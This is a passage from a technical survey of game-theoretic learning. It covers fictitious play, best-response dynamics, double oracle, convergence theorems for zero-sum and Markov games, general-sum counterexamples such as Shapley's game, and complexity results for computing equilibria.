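| 14–21 | heads | heads | 11, 10 | 15, 6 | 0.48 |
| 22–31 | heads | tails | 21, 10 | 15, 16 | 0.39 |

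The players cycle through the same four pairs of actions, in the same order, as under alternating best response. But they stay at each pair for longer and longer, because as the record of past play grows, it takes more rounds to change the best response to it. The gap after t rounds is about 2/√t, so it takes roughly 10,000 rounds to bring it down to 0.02. The averages approach the equilibrium of half heads and half tails, but the actions never stop changing. The average is therefore the useful output of fictitious play, rather than the last response.

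Averaging the policies from an ordinary best-response cycle does not always give a Nash equilibrium. If player 1 wins 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, both players choose heads with probability 1/3 in the new equilibrium. Alternating best response still visits the four pairs equally often, so its averages stay at 1/2, with a Nash gap of 1. Under fictitious play, player 1 switches to heads when player 2's share of heads rises above 1/3, and player 2 switches to tails when player 1's share of heads rises above 1/3. Each player's switches push the other's average back towards 1/3.

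Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in every finite one-shot zero-sum game. Monderer and Shapley proved the same in 1996 for games where all players share the same payoff. In some general-sum games, the averages never converge.

### Brown's alternating version

In most accounts of fictitious play, both players move at once, as in the table. Ulrich Berger pointed out in 2007 that in Brown's original procedure the players took turns, and the second player responded to a record that already included the first player's newest action. Brown's procedure was therefore alternating best response, except that each player responded to the whole record of the opponent's actions instead of the opponent's latest policy.

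Berger showed that convergence in games with an ordinal potential has a short proof when players take turns. Suppose player 1 last played action i and now switches to i′. Action i was at least as good as i′ against player 2's earlier record of actions. Player 2 then played j, and i′ is better against the record that includes j. So i′ must be better than i against j. Every switch therefore improves the mover's payoff against the other player's latest action, which raises the potential, so the switching has to stop. The final pair is an equilibrium because each player's record comes to consist almost entirely of that player's final action.

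The argument fails if both players can switch in the same round. In the coordination game, where both players earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, suppose one player starts at A and the other at B. Under simultaneous fictitious play, they switch together every two rounds and never match. Their averages approach half A and half B, which is an equilibrium. Yet they earn nothing, whereas two players who randomised independently in those proportions would earn ½ per round on average. Under Brown's version, the first response ends the mismatch.

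In matching pennies the order of moves matters less. Brown's version has a gap of 0.33 after 18 rounds, compared with 0.44 for simultaneous play.

### Why the gap shrinks

The convergence proof is simplest in continuous time. Let x and y be the two populations' mixes of actions, and let a and b be best responses to y and x. In continuous-time best-response dynamics, each mix moves towards the best response at a rate equal to the remaining distance:

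dx/dt = a − x,  dy/dt = b − y

Fictitious play is a step-by-step version of a process in which members of a population reconsider at random times and switch to whatever is currently best. Its kth step covers about 1/k of the distance to the current best response, so k rounds correspond to about ln k units of continuous time.

Christopher Harris proved in 1998 that these dynamics converge in one-shot zero-sum games. Let M be the matrix of player 1's payoffs. Player 1 could earn aᵀMy by responding to y, and player 2 could hold player 1 to xᵀMb by responding to x. The gap G is the difference between the two, aᵀMy − xᵀMb. As y moves towards b, the first quantity changes at the rate aᵀMb − aᵀMy. As x moves towards a, the second changes at the rate aᵀMb − xᵀMb. When one rate is subtracted from the other, aᵀMb cancels, which leaves

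dG/dt = −(aᵀMy − xᵀMb) = −G

The gap therefore shrinks like e⁻ᵗ for any zero-sum payoffs. The decline continues when the best response changes, because the old and new responses have the same payoff at that moment. The cancellation depends on the zero-sum assumption, since otherwise aᵀMb would appear with two different payoff matrices.

Since k rounds correspond to ln k units of time, this suggests a gap proportional to 1/k. In matching pennies, the gap would then be about 0.06 after 31 rounds, but the table shows 0.39. The actual gap is larger because a player in discrete time overshoots, noticing only afterwards that the opponent's average has crossed the tipping point. The gap multiplied by the number of rounds rises by 2 around each switch and is otherwise constant, so the speed of convergence depends on how often the players switch.

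### How slow it can be

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap always shrinks at least as fast as a constant times 1/√t. The proven bound was much weaker, proportional to t^(−1/(m+n−2)) when the players have m and n actions, or t^(−1/18) when each has ten.

Daskalakis and Pan found the first counterexamples in 2014, but these needed a tie-breaking rule that keeps changing to slow the process down. With a fixed rule, other researchers later proved Karlin's rate for the same games and for generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors. The conjecture remained open without adversarial tie-breaking until Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a game with ten actions per player in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/3).

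Wang's game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. In a single copy, fictitious play repeats actions in runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and more rounds, so switches become rare and the gap falls like 1/√t. In the combined game, play moves from one copy to the next, and the links between the copies cancel much of the earlier progress, so each copy restarts with shorter runs. The kth visit to a copy lasts about k² rounds and adds an amount proportional to k to the cumulative gap. After k visits, about k³ rounds have passed and the cumulative gap is proportional to k², so the gap per round is proportional to 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

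Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that fictitious play can converge even more slowly. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. They developed the games with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and a computer has checked the proof. Halving the gap takes four times as many rounds at Karlin's rate, but 256 times as many in their game with 76 actions per player, where k is 8.

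No single power of t therefore bounds the gap in all zero-sum games. But these games are purpose-built, and Abernethy and colleagues note that experiments had long agreed with Karlin's rate. Nobody has a general description of the games that satisfy Karlin's rate. The exponent shrinks like 1/√n in the new games but like 1/n in the classical bound, so we also don't know whether games with n actions can be as slow as the bound allows.

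Fictitious play is not guaranteed to converge quickly under common payoffs either. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that in potential games it can be exponentially slow in the worst case.

### Markov games: learning actions and values at two speeds

A player could run fictitious play on the one-shot game whose actions are whole deterministic policies. But that game has exponentially many actions, and its equilibrium can differ from that of the Markov game, as in the token game.

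Researchers instead apply fictitious play in each state separately. For each state s, a player keeps the average of the opponent's past actions there and an estimate Q(s,a,b) of the value of each pair of actions. As in the one-shot games of the Hoffman–Karp scheme, Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value V of the next state. The player then chooses the action with the highest average Q against the opponent's past actions in that state. This action is a best response in the one-shot game but not a full best response in the induced decision process, because V is an estimate that may be wrong.

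Robinson's theorem assumes fixed payoffs, but the payoffs of these one-shot games change whenever V does. The usual remedy is to update V more slowly than the records of actions. The payoffs then stay nearly fixed for long enough that the records can approach an equilibrium of the current game. The players therefore stay close to equilibrium as V changes, so V moves towards the value of the one-shot game, as in Shapley's value iteration.

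The one-state game in which the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak scheme cycled between V = 12 and V = 4 shows the difference. At V = 12 the one-shot game has value 10, so a slow update moves V down towards 10. Below 10, player 1's best row changes, and the value of the one-shot game becomes 6 + V/4. V then continues to 8, the true value, and stays there.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Leslie, Perkins and Xu proved in 2020 that this idea works in zero-sum Markov games, in continuous time. Their players share one estimate of the future value V, the average of the one-shot payoffs so far. Because both players use the same estimate, one player's payoff in every one-shot game is the other's loss, so Harris's proof applies to each state.

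Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, replaced the shared estimate with a separate Q for each player, who need not know that the game is zero-sum. After c visits to a state, a player moves its record of the opponent's play in that state towards the opponent's latest action by a fraction α_c, and moves its Q values by a fraction β_c. Both fractions must tend to zero while their sums diverge, and β_c/α_c must also tend to zero. The choices α_c = c^(−0.6) and β_c = c^(−0.9) meet these conditions. With them, the Q values move about an eighth as fast as the records after 1,000 visits, and about one sixty-third as fast after a million.

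When the players keep separate estimates, the one-shot games are generally not zero-sum during learning. Each player values a state at what its best response would earn against the other's record. If the Q values add up to zero, the two players' valuations add up to the Nash gap of the records, which is positive until the records reach equilibrium, so together the players overestimate what they can earn. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar prove that this excess vanishes, because the records approach equilibrium quickly and discounting shrinks any excess already in the Q values. The records then converge to a stationary equilibrium with probability 1 if play visits every state infinitely often.

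They also cover players who do not know the payoffs or transition probabilities. These players still observe the opponent's actions, and they explore by choosing a random action with probability ε. The policies then converge only approximately. At γ = 0.9 with payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound on how much each player could still gain by changing policy is about 160,000 times ε. No player can gain more than 20 in such a game, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.0001.

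Baudin and Laraki used a shared estimate again and extended convergence to common-payoff games. In those games, V may change as fast as the records of actions, because players who respond to each other mostly raise the common payoff. In zero-sum games, their result still requires V to change more slowly than the records. If V changes at a fixed fraction of the records' speed, they prove convergence only to an approximate equilibrium, with an error proportional to that fraction, so their algorithm for zero-sum games halves the fraction at set times.

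In *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller*, Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022) proved that separate estimates also work with common payoffs if only one player's actions affect the next state. The other players' actions then affect only the immediate reward, so errors in their estimates of future value cannot distort their choices. The theorem would not cover a fishery in which inspectors influenced fines but not the fish stock. Only the boats would affect the next state, but boats and inspectors have neither common nor opposite payoffs.

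| Theorem | Payoffs | Estimates of V | Speed of V | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, Perkins and Xu | zero-sum | shared | slower | continuous time |
| Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar | zero-sum | separate | slower | play visits every state infinitely often |
| Baudin and Laraki | common | shared | same or slower | every state reachable from every other, or updates in all states at once |
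| Baudin and Laraki | zero-sum | shared | slower, in stages | as for common payoffs |
| Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar | zero-sum or common | separate | slower | one player controls the transitions; known model, updates in all states at once |

All these theorems assume that both players follow the same rule. *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues, 2023) allows players to differ in what they observe, how much they explore and how fast they learn. If their learning speeds differ, the proof requires the discount factor to be small enough, which excludes very patient players.

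### Smoothed responses and the number of samples

None of these theorems bounds how long convergence takes. The known bounds are for smoothed best responses, which favour good actions without excluding the others. The usual form, softmax, chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(q(a)/τ), where q(a) is the action's estimated payoff and τ > 0 is the temperature. As τ approaches zero, this becomes an exact best response.

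*Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses players who see only their own rewards, not the opponent's actions. In a one-shot game, each player updates its estimate of q for the action it has just taken, then moves its policy a small step towards the smoothed response to q. The policy must change more slowly than the estimates, so that the opponent looks nearly stationary while a player estimates q. In Markov games, the players run this process in every state with V fixed, then update V and repeat.

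The current policies themselves converge, unlike in fictitious play. But for a fixed temperature τ, they converge to an equilibrium of smoothed responses. In the original one-shot game, this equilibrium can have a Nash gap of up to 2τ ln A, where A is the larger number of actions. With two actions, keeping this bound below 0.1 requires a τ of about 0.07. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, softmax can then choose the worse action as rarely as once in a trillion rounds. A player that hardly ever tries an action cannot tell whether it has become a good one. The bound on the number of samples grows exponentially as the target gap shrinks.

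Chen and colleagues solve this by mixing a small amount of uniform randomisation into the softmax response. The number of samples needed for a Nash gap of ε is then at most proportional to ε⁻⁸, ignoring logarithmic factors, in both one-shot and Markov games. This bound is polynomial in 1/ε, but halving ε multiplies it by 256.

Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, replace softmax with smoothing based on Tsallis entropy, under which the probabilities of poor actions fall polynomially instead of exponentially. In the two-action example with the same limit on the bias, no action's probability can fall below about one in 1,200. This lets them assume only that play keeps returning to every state under at least one pair of policies. Earlier proofs commonly required play to reach every state reasonably fast under every pair, which fails if one player can keep the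 other out of some state.

Under the weaker assumption, the bound on the number of samples is proportional to ε⁻⁸⁰, so halving ε multiplies it by about 10²⁴. The learning rates also depend on properties of the game that players usually do not know. The result shows that a polynomial number of samples is enough, but it does not give a useful estimate of how long an actual run would take.

### Double oracle: responding to an equilibrium of stored policies

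Fictitious play gives every past response equal weight, including early ones that later responses have made useless. The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, chooses the weights by solving a small game.

1. Store one policy for each player.
2. Treat the stored policies as actions in a one-shot game, and compute an equilibrium of it.
3. Compute each player's best response, among all policies, to the other's equilibrium mixture.
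4. If neither player gains by switching to its response, stop. Otherwise add the responses to the store and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only rock. The best response is paper, so both add it. In the game restricted to rock and paper, the equilibrium is for both to choose paper, so both add scissors, the best response to paper. In the equilibrium of the full game, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. No response improves on this, so the algorithm stops. Alternating best response would keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

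Zhang and Sandholm (2024) explain in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* why the algorithm must end. If both responses are already in the store, neither can improve on the equilibrium of the stored policies, so the Nash gap is zero. Otherwise, the round adds at least one new policy, which can happen only finitely many times because there are finitely many policies. For zero-sum games, linear programming solves step 2 quickly.

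Step 3 is harder in a Markov game than responding to a single stationary policy, because a best response to a mixture of stored policies may need memory. Zhang and Sandholm allow for this by letting policies depend on everything a player has observed. The number of such policies is finite because their games end after a limited number of steps. A discounted game that never ends has infinitely many policies with memory, so the argument does not apply.

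Lanctot and colleagues generalised the loop in 2017 under the name policy-space response oracles. Players may weight the stored policies by any rule, and their responses may be approximate. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives ordinary best-response dynamics, equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Allowing approximate responses lets players train neural policies against stored opponents in games too large to write down. Zhang and Sandholm report that such methods have reached strong play in games like StarCraft after tens or hundreds of rounds.

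### Games in which double oracle takes exponentially many rounds

Double oracle is guaranteed to end, but it can be slow. In one of Zhang and Sandholm's examples, player 1 writes a string of k bits, one at a time, and player 2 wins only by guessing every bit correctly. In equilibrium, both players toss a fair coin for each bit, which is simple to describe as a stationary policy. But double oracle stores deterministic policies, and a mixture of these reproduces the coin tosses only if it includes all 2ᵏ strings. With 20 bits, that is over a million policies for each player.

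An approximate equilibrium is much easier to find in this game. After 2t rounds each player has about t strings, and choosing among them at random gives a gap of roughly 1/t. The game therefore shows only that finding an exact equilibrium can take many rounds.

In another example, even a good approximation of the equilibrium takes many rounds. Both players choose a number from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1, and the higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose 2ᵏ − 1. If the highest number in the store is 500, the best response to any mixture of stored numbers is at most 501, because the bonus makes a narrow win more profitable than a wide one. The highest stored number therefore rises by at most one per round. For k = 20 and random starting numbers, it takes at least 350,000 rounds on average to reach 2ᵏ − 1, and the Nash gap stays large until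 then. Alternating best response also moves up one number at a time, so responding to the equilibrium mixture has no advantage here.

The players can write their numbers bit by bit, so the number of states in this game is only proportional to k. The best responses and the equilibria in step 2 are unique in every round, so no tie-breaking rule could help. However, the players do not observe the state. For games in which they do, Zhang and Sandholm's lower bound depends on unfavorable tie-breaking. Zhang and Sandholm drop the bonus for a narrow win, which makes every higher number an equally good response, and assume that the algorithm always picks the lowest of them. If it picked the highest instead, it would finish almost at once.

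Some variants of double oracle avoid exponentially many rounds by building up the game tree piece by piece instead of storing whole policies. They finish in polynomially many rounds in the size of the tree. But the tree has a separate branch for every history. If two players each write 20 bits, a game with a few dozen states can have 4²⁰ histories, about a trillion.

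## General-sum games: known failures and what they prove

Responding to an opponent's average past play ends the cycling when the players' payoffs are opposite or identical, but with general-sum payoffs the cycling can go on forever. Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1964 with a one-shot game in which each player has three actions. The table gives a standard version. Player 1 chooses the row, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

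| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Action 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Action 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 wants to choose the same action as player 2. Player 2 wants to be one action ahead, where action 1 comes after action 3. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3 and earn 1/3 per round.

Alternating best response cycles in this game. If both players are at action 1, player 2 moves to 2, player 1 follows, player 2 moves to 3, and after six turns they are back where they started. Fictitious play visits the same six action pairs in the same order. If both players start at action 1 and repeat their last action when indifferent, they spend 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and 19 rounds at the six pairs, so the first circuit takes 45 rounds. The second takes 596 and the third 6,067.

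In matching pennies the runs also get longer, but only by two rounds at a time, so each new run is a smaller share of the record and the averages settle. In Shapley's game, from the fifth run on, each run's length is the sum of the lengths of the runs one and three places earlier, plus 3 rounds. The ninth run, for example, lasts 44 + 19 + 3 = 66 rounds. The run lengths eventually grow by a factor of about 1.47 each time, so the latest run always makes up about 32% of the record. Each action's share of a player's record therefore keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

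Cycling gives the players a higher combined payoff than equilibrium does, 1 per round instead of 2/3, because one of them earns 1 at each of the six pairs.

### A two-state game with one controller

Schoenmakers, Flesch and Thuijsman (2007), in *Fictitious play in stochastic games*, found a similar failure in a Markov game with two states. In each state, player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, and player 2 chooses Left or Right.

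| | State 1, Left | State 1, Right | State 2, Left | State 2, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 7, 1 | 2, 0 | 4, 1 |

Only player 1 affects the transitions. From either state, Top leads to state 1 with probability 0.9 and to state 2 with probability 0.1, and Bottom swaps these probabilities. Each player tries to maximize their long-run average payoff per step, with no discounting.

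Player 2 cannot influence the state, so its best response is to play Left against Top and Right against Bottom. Player 1's best response depends on g₁ and g₂, the probabilities that player 2 plays Left in states 1 and 2.

| Player 1's choice in state 1, state 2 | Player 1's long-run average payoff |
|---|---|
| Top, Top | 3.8 − 1.8g₁ − 0.2g₂ |
| Top, Bottom | 4 − g₁ − g₂ |
| Bottom, Bottom | 4.3 − 0.7g₁ − 1.8g₂ |
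| Bottom, Top | 4.5 − 3.5g₁ − g₂ |

At g₁ = 0.2 and g₂ = 0.45, all four of player 1's policies earn 3.35. Player 2 is also indifferent if player 1 mixes evenly in both states, and these strategies together form the only stationary equilibrium. Anywhere else, the players' best responses cycle. Once player 2 has matched one of player 1's policies, player 1's best response is the policy in the next row of the table, and after the last row it returns to the first.

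In the version of fictitious play that Schoenmakers and colleagues study, both players update at the same time, and each computes a full best response to the average of the other's past policies. Each update changes a whole policy and does not represent a move during play. The process goes through eight pairs of policies in a fixed order, with player 1 switching policy first and player 2 following, in alternation.

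To show that the averages never converge, Schoenmakers and colleagues first analyse a simpler path in which player 2 immediately matches player 1. The point (g₁, g₂) then moves straight toward player 1's current policy and changes direction whenever player 1's best response changes. One such path is a closed orbit around the equilibrium, with corners at about (0.79, 0.67), (0.09, 0.08), (0.02, 0.84) and (0.70, 0.95).

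Other paths converge to this orbit, and those that start near the equilibrium quickly move away from the equilibrium. Suppose g₁ exceeds its equilibrium value by ε when player 1 switches from Top, Bottom to Bottom, Bottom. One lap later, the excess is 225ε/(1 + 380ε). An excess of 0.001 grows to 0.16 after one lap and 0.58 after two, close to the value of 0.59 on the orbit. In the actual process, player 2 matches with a delay, and Schoenmakers and colleagues prove that the process's average always stays outside the orbit.

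This kind of failure is easy to miss in practice because a run that is only moving slowly can look as if it has converged. The total number of updates at the end of one lap of the orbit is 225 times the total at its start. After 10,000 updates, one more changes an average by at most 0.0001.

The cycle above occurs when player 1 maximizes long-run average payoffs. If player 1 discounts future payoffs instead, plain alternation follows the same cycle only when the discount factor γ is above 0.9375. At γ = 0.9 it stops when player 1 chooses Bottom in state 1 and Top in state 2, and player 2 matches. Player 1 then prefers the immediate payoff of 7 in state 1 to a better chance of staying there. The example therefore shows that a single controller does not guarantee convergence, although it helped in the theorems for common and opposite payoffs, but it does not show that fictitious play fails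 at every discount factor.

### What Q-values leave out

An obvious way to extend Shapley's value iteration to general-sum games is to compute an equilibrium of the one-shot game in each state and use its payoffs as the new values. This game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that no such rule makes the method work in general. The Q-values of a policy pair are each player's expected total payoffs from every state and choice of actions, if both players follow the pair afterwards. Existing methods computed Q-values first and derived the policies from them, but two games can have the same equilibrium Q-values and different equilibrium policies.

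The token game, in which every run of alternation cycled, is an example. In its only stationary equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to whoever holds the token. When player 2 holds it, keeping is worth 7 to player 1 and sending is worth 3. If player 1's reward is raised by 0.25 whenever player 1 sends the token or player 2 keeps it, the equilibrium changes. Player 2 now sends with probability 1/2 instead of 5/12, which lowers the value of state 2 to player 1 from 16/3 to 5. This exactly offsets the higher rewards, since 0.25 + ¾ × 5 = 4 and 3.25 + ¾ × 5 = 7. Every Q-value is the same as before, so no algorithm can determine from the Q-values alone whether player 2 should send with probability 5/12 or 1/2.

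The information is missing because a player who randomises in equilibrium is indifferent between its actions, so its own Q-values are equal and do not determine the probabilities. The probabilities must instead keep the other player indifferent. Storing the state values as well would distinguish the two games in the example. Zinkevich and colleagues mention this as a possible remedy, but they knew of no algorithm that used it.

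Alternating best response stores policies and optimises one side at a time, while value iteration solves for both sides together in each state. The theorem becomes relevant when a best-response method represents policies by Q-values, as many reinforcement learning methods do. Such a method can learn every Q-value correctly and still be unable to recover the equilibrium.

### Cyclic equilibria

When value iteration fails to converge, its output can still be useful. Zinkevich and colleagues define a cyclic equilibrium as a fixed sequence of stationary policies that the players repeat, in which no player can gain by deviating at any point. The players need a shared clock, but they do not react to each other's past actions as they would under tit-for-tat.

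In the token game, value iteration that starts with all values at 0 settles into a repeating sequence of five policy pairs. Each round adds a step at the start of the game, so the players follow the sequence in reverse.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, if it holds the token | keep | keep | keep | send | send |
| Player 2, if it holds the token | keep | keep | send | send | keep |

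At every step, the player with the token expects more than the 4 it would get in the stationary equilibrium. Player 1 expects at least 5.19 and player 2 at least 4.28. Unlike in the cycles of alternating best response, each player plans for the other's future changes.

Zinkevich and colleagues tested value iteration on random games with γ = ¾, deterministic transitions and whole-number rewards from 0 to 99. They generated 1,000 turn-taking games for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions. Of the games in which value iteration did not reach a stationary equilibrium, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and the rest had one. Value iteration converged to a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99% of the games.

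Games with simultaneous moves were harder. In 26 of 100 random games with ten states and three actions per player, none of eight selection rules led to a stationary equilibrium. The rule that maximises the players' total payoff still converged to a cyclic correlated equilibrium about 99% of the time. A correlated equilibrium requires a referee to recommend actions to the players.

### Equilibria that repel best responses

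Alternating best responses can also converge in every run and still miss some equilibria. Suppose two firms each choose an investment level between 0 and 1, and each firm's best response to a rival's level x is 3x² − 2x³. The game has three equilibria: both firms invest 0, both invest ½, or both invest 1. If one firm starts at 0.51, the other responds with 0.515, the first responds with 0.522, and after twelve turns the level is above 0.99. A start at 0.49 leads to 0. The procedure reaches the ½ equilibrium only if it starts exactly there.

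At the middle equilibrium each response curve has a slope of 1.5, so an error grows by a factor of 2.25 over two turns. If a firm moves only a fraction λ of the way to where two full turns would take it, the error still grows, by a factor of 1 + 1.25λ. Smaller steps can help when responses overshoot and errors change sign, but here they only slow the movement away from equilibrium. When each side makes a single continuous choice, an unstable equilibrium like this one always lies between two that attract best responses, because the combined response curve has to cross the diagonal upwards between two downward crossings.

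Economists have run into this problem in dynamic oligopoly models, which are Markov games between firms that invest and compete over many periods. In 1994 Ariel Pakes and Paul McGuire published an algorithm for these models that became widely used. Each pass sets every firm's policy to its best choice in each state, given the rivals' current policies and the current estimates of future value, and then updates those estimates.

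In 2010 David Besanko, Ulrich Doraszelski, Yaroslav Kryukov and Mark Satterthwaite studied an industry in which costs fall as firms gain experience and rise as they forget. They started from a known equilibrium and followed it as they gradually changed the model's parameters. They found several equilibria for some parameter values, and the Pakes–McGuire algorithm could not reach a substantial share of them. Getting the same answer every time from best-response iteration is therefore not evidence that a game has only one equilibrium. An equilibrium the algorithm cannot reach can still be a reasonable prediction, since firms may reach it by a different route.

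### Adjusting without knowing the other side's payoffs

These failures all concern particular procedures, but *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves a result about a whole class. No uncoupled procedure that adjusts smoothly in continuous time converges to equilibrium in every game, even if each game has only one equilibrium. A procedure is uncoupled if each player's adjustments depend on everyone's current policies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Alternating best response and fictitious play are both uncoupled. The theorem also requires small errors near the equilibrium to shrink exponentially.

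One of their proofs uses a three-player game by James Jordan in which each player has two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three players choose each action with probability 1/2.

Suppose player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that player 1's equilibrium probability becomes 0.51 while the others stay at ½. A convergent rule must keep player 1 at 0.51 at this new equilibrium. Player 1's own payoffs have not changed, and an uncoupled rule does not use player 3's payoffs to adjust player 1's probability, so the rule must also keep player 1 at 0.51 in the original game when the others are at ½. The same argument applies to any other probability near ½. Player 1's error therefore has no direct effect on its own correction, and the same is true of players 2 and 3. This means the matrix that describes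 small movements around the equilibrium has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. They cannot all have negative real parts, as they would need to for errors to shrink.

Hart and Mas-Colell prove the same for two players using a different game, in which each player chooses a point in a disk. An uncoupled rule uses enough information for each player to recognise a best response, so the players can tell when they are in equilibrium, but that information is not enough to guarantee that they reach one.

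The theorem allows uncoupled rules that converge in special classes of games, such as zero-sum and potential games, where knowing one's own payoffs also gives information about the other side's. It also allows rules that stay near equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving it. In 2006, Hart and Mas-Colell described an uncoupled procedure that uses randomness to reach approximate equilibria. The restriction to uncoupled rules is irrelevant to someone who computes both populations' policies on one computer and can use both payoff functions at every step.

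### Continuous rules and loops of equilibria

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the restriction on information. It presents a one-shot game in which no deterministic rule that moves continuously from the current pair of policies to the next can have exactly the equilibria as its long-run behaviour, even if the rule uses both players' payoffs.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
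|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria. One can start at row 1, column 1, visit all six and return by changing one player's action at a time. The mixtures along the way are also equilibria, so together they form a closed loop. The set of all policy pairs has no hole, so a continuous rule cannot pull all of it onto this loop, just as one cannot pull a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it. Some starting points must therefore remain away from the equilibria, or the rule must treat some other behaviour as permanent.

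In this game, alternating best response reaches one of the six equilibria from any pair of deterministic policies after at most one change of policy. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee for continuous replacements of the procedure, but it does not apply to alternating best response itself, because best responses change discontinuously. The failures of alternating best response come from other games.

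The game is also unusual because it depends on exact ties between payoffs. For games without such ties, Milionis and colleagues give a simple rule that picks one equilibrium and moves straight toward it, at a speed proportional to the Nash gap. However, one has to find the equilibrium first. For approximate equilibria, the impossibility holds even in games without ties. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it holds for tolerances up to about 0.09 and for a set of games with positive volume. This result applies only to rules whose long-run behaviour covers all the approximate equilibria and nothing else, so a rule that settles at one of them is still possible.

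Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that the real obstacle is computation. They point out that some rules do converge from every start under a less strict definition of convergence, but each known one requires an intractable calculation at every step. They conjecture that a rule with polynomial-time steps that converges in every game would imply P = PPAD. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is among the hardest of them, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

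Such a rule might take exponentially many steps, so easy steps alone would not contradict the difficulty of finding an equilibrium, and a proof would have to deal with this. Biggar and colleagues prove the conjecture for the rule that moves straight toward one equilibrium. They also show that no rule can have both easy steps and an easily computed measure of progress unless PPAD equals the class CLS, which most researchers think is smaller. For the general case, they show that one common type of proof is unlikely to succeed.

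The loop problem also affects local equilibria, where neither player can gain to first order by a small change. In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) constructed a zero-sum game in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoffs are quadratic. Its local equilibria consist of a six-edged loop and a separate point. For this game, no continuous deterministic method can keep every local equilibrium fixed and also make the whole set stably attract every starting point. This result covers gradient methods with momentum or other finite memory, but not methods that use randomness, jump, or aim for one selected equilibrium.

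### How hard a stationary equilibrium is to compute

Complexity theory, unlike the topological theorems, limits how fast an algorithm can compute an equilibrium directly. A one-shot game is a Markov game with one state and γ = 0, so finding a stationary equilibrium is at least as hard as any problem in PPAD. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) proves that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium, with each policy close to a best response from every state, is in PPAD, even at very high precision. This problem is therefore unlikely to be NP-hard, and adding states does not move it into a harder class.

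Games in which players take turns avoid one source of difficulty, because no state contains a one-shot game with simultaneous moves. If such a game ends after a fixed number of steps, backward induction solves it quickly. The player who moves last picks its best action, the player before it takes this into account, and so on. But the resulting policies can change from step to step.

Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that finding stationary equilibrium policies in turn-taking games with many players is PPAD-hard, even at a fixed discount factor. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that the problem remains hard with only two players and a fixed level of accuracy. At a fixed discount factor, backward induction over enough steps still gives an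 approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, so the difficulty in turn-taking games comes from requiring the same policy at every step.

These results limit what any version of alternating best response can achieve. Each exact response takes polynomial time, so if some scheme for choosing and combining responses always reached an approximate stationary equilibrium after polynomially many turns, with little other computation, P would equal PPAD. The results do not exclude schemes that are usually fast, or that always converge but sometimes take exponentially many turns. They also concern how the work grows with the size of the game, so they have little bearing on a fishery model with ten states.

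Jin and colleagues also identify a class of turn-taking games in which best responses do work. In these games, each player gets a reward in only one state, which it controls, and that reward always has the same sign. These games have a potential after an order-preserving transformation of the payoffs. Best responses that ignore small gains then find an approximate deterministic equilibrium in polynomial time. The condition is narrow because it excludes any game in which one player's choice directly changes another's reward.

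### Correlated equilibria as a target

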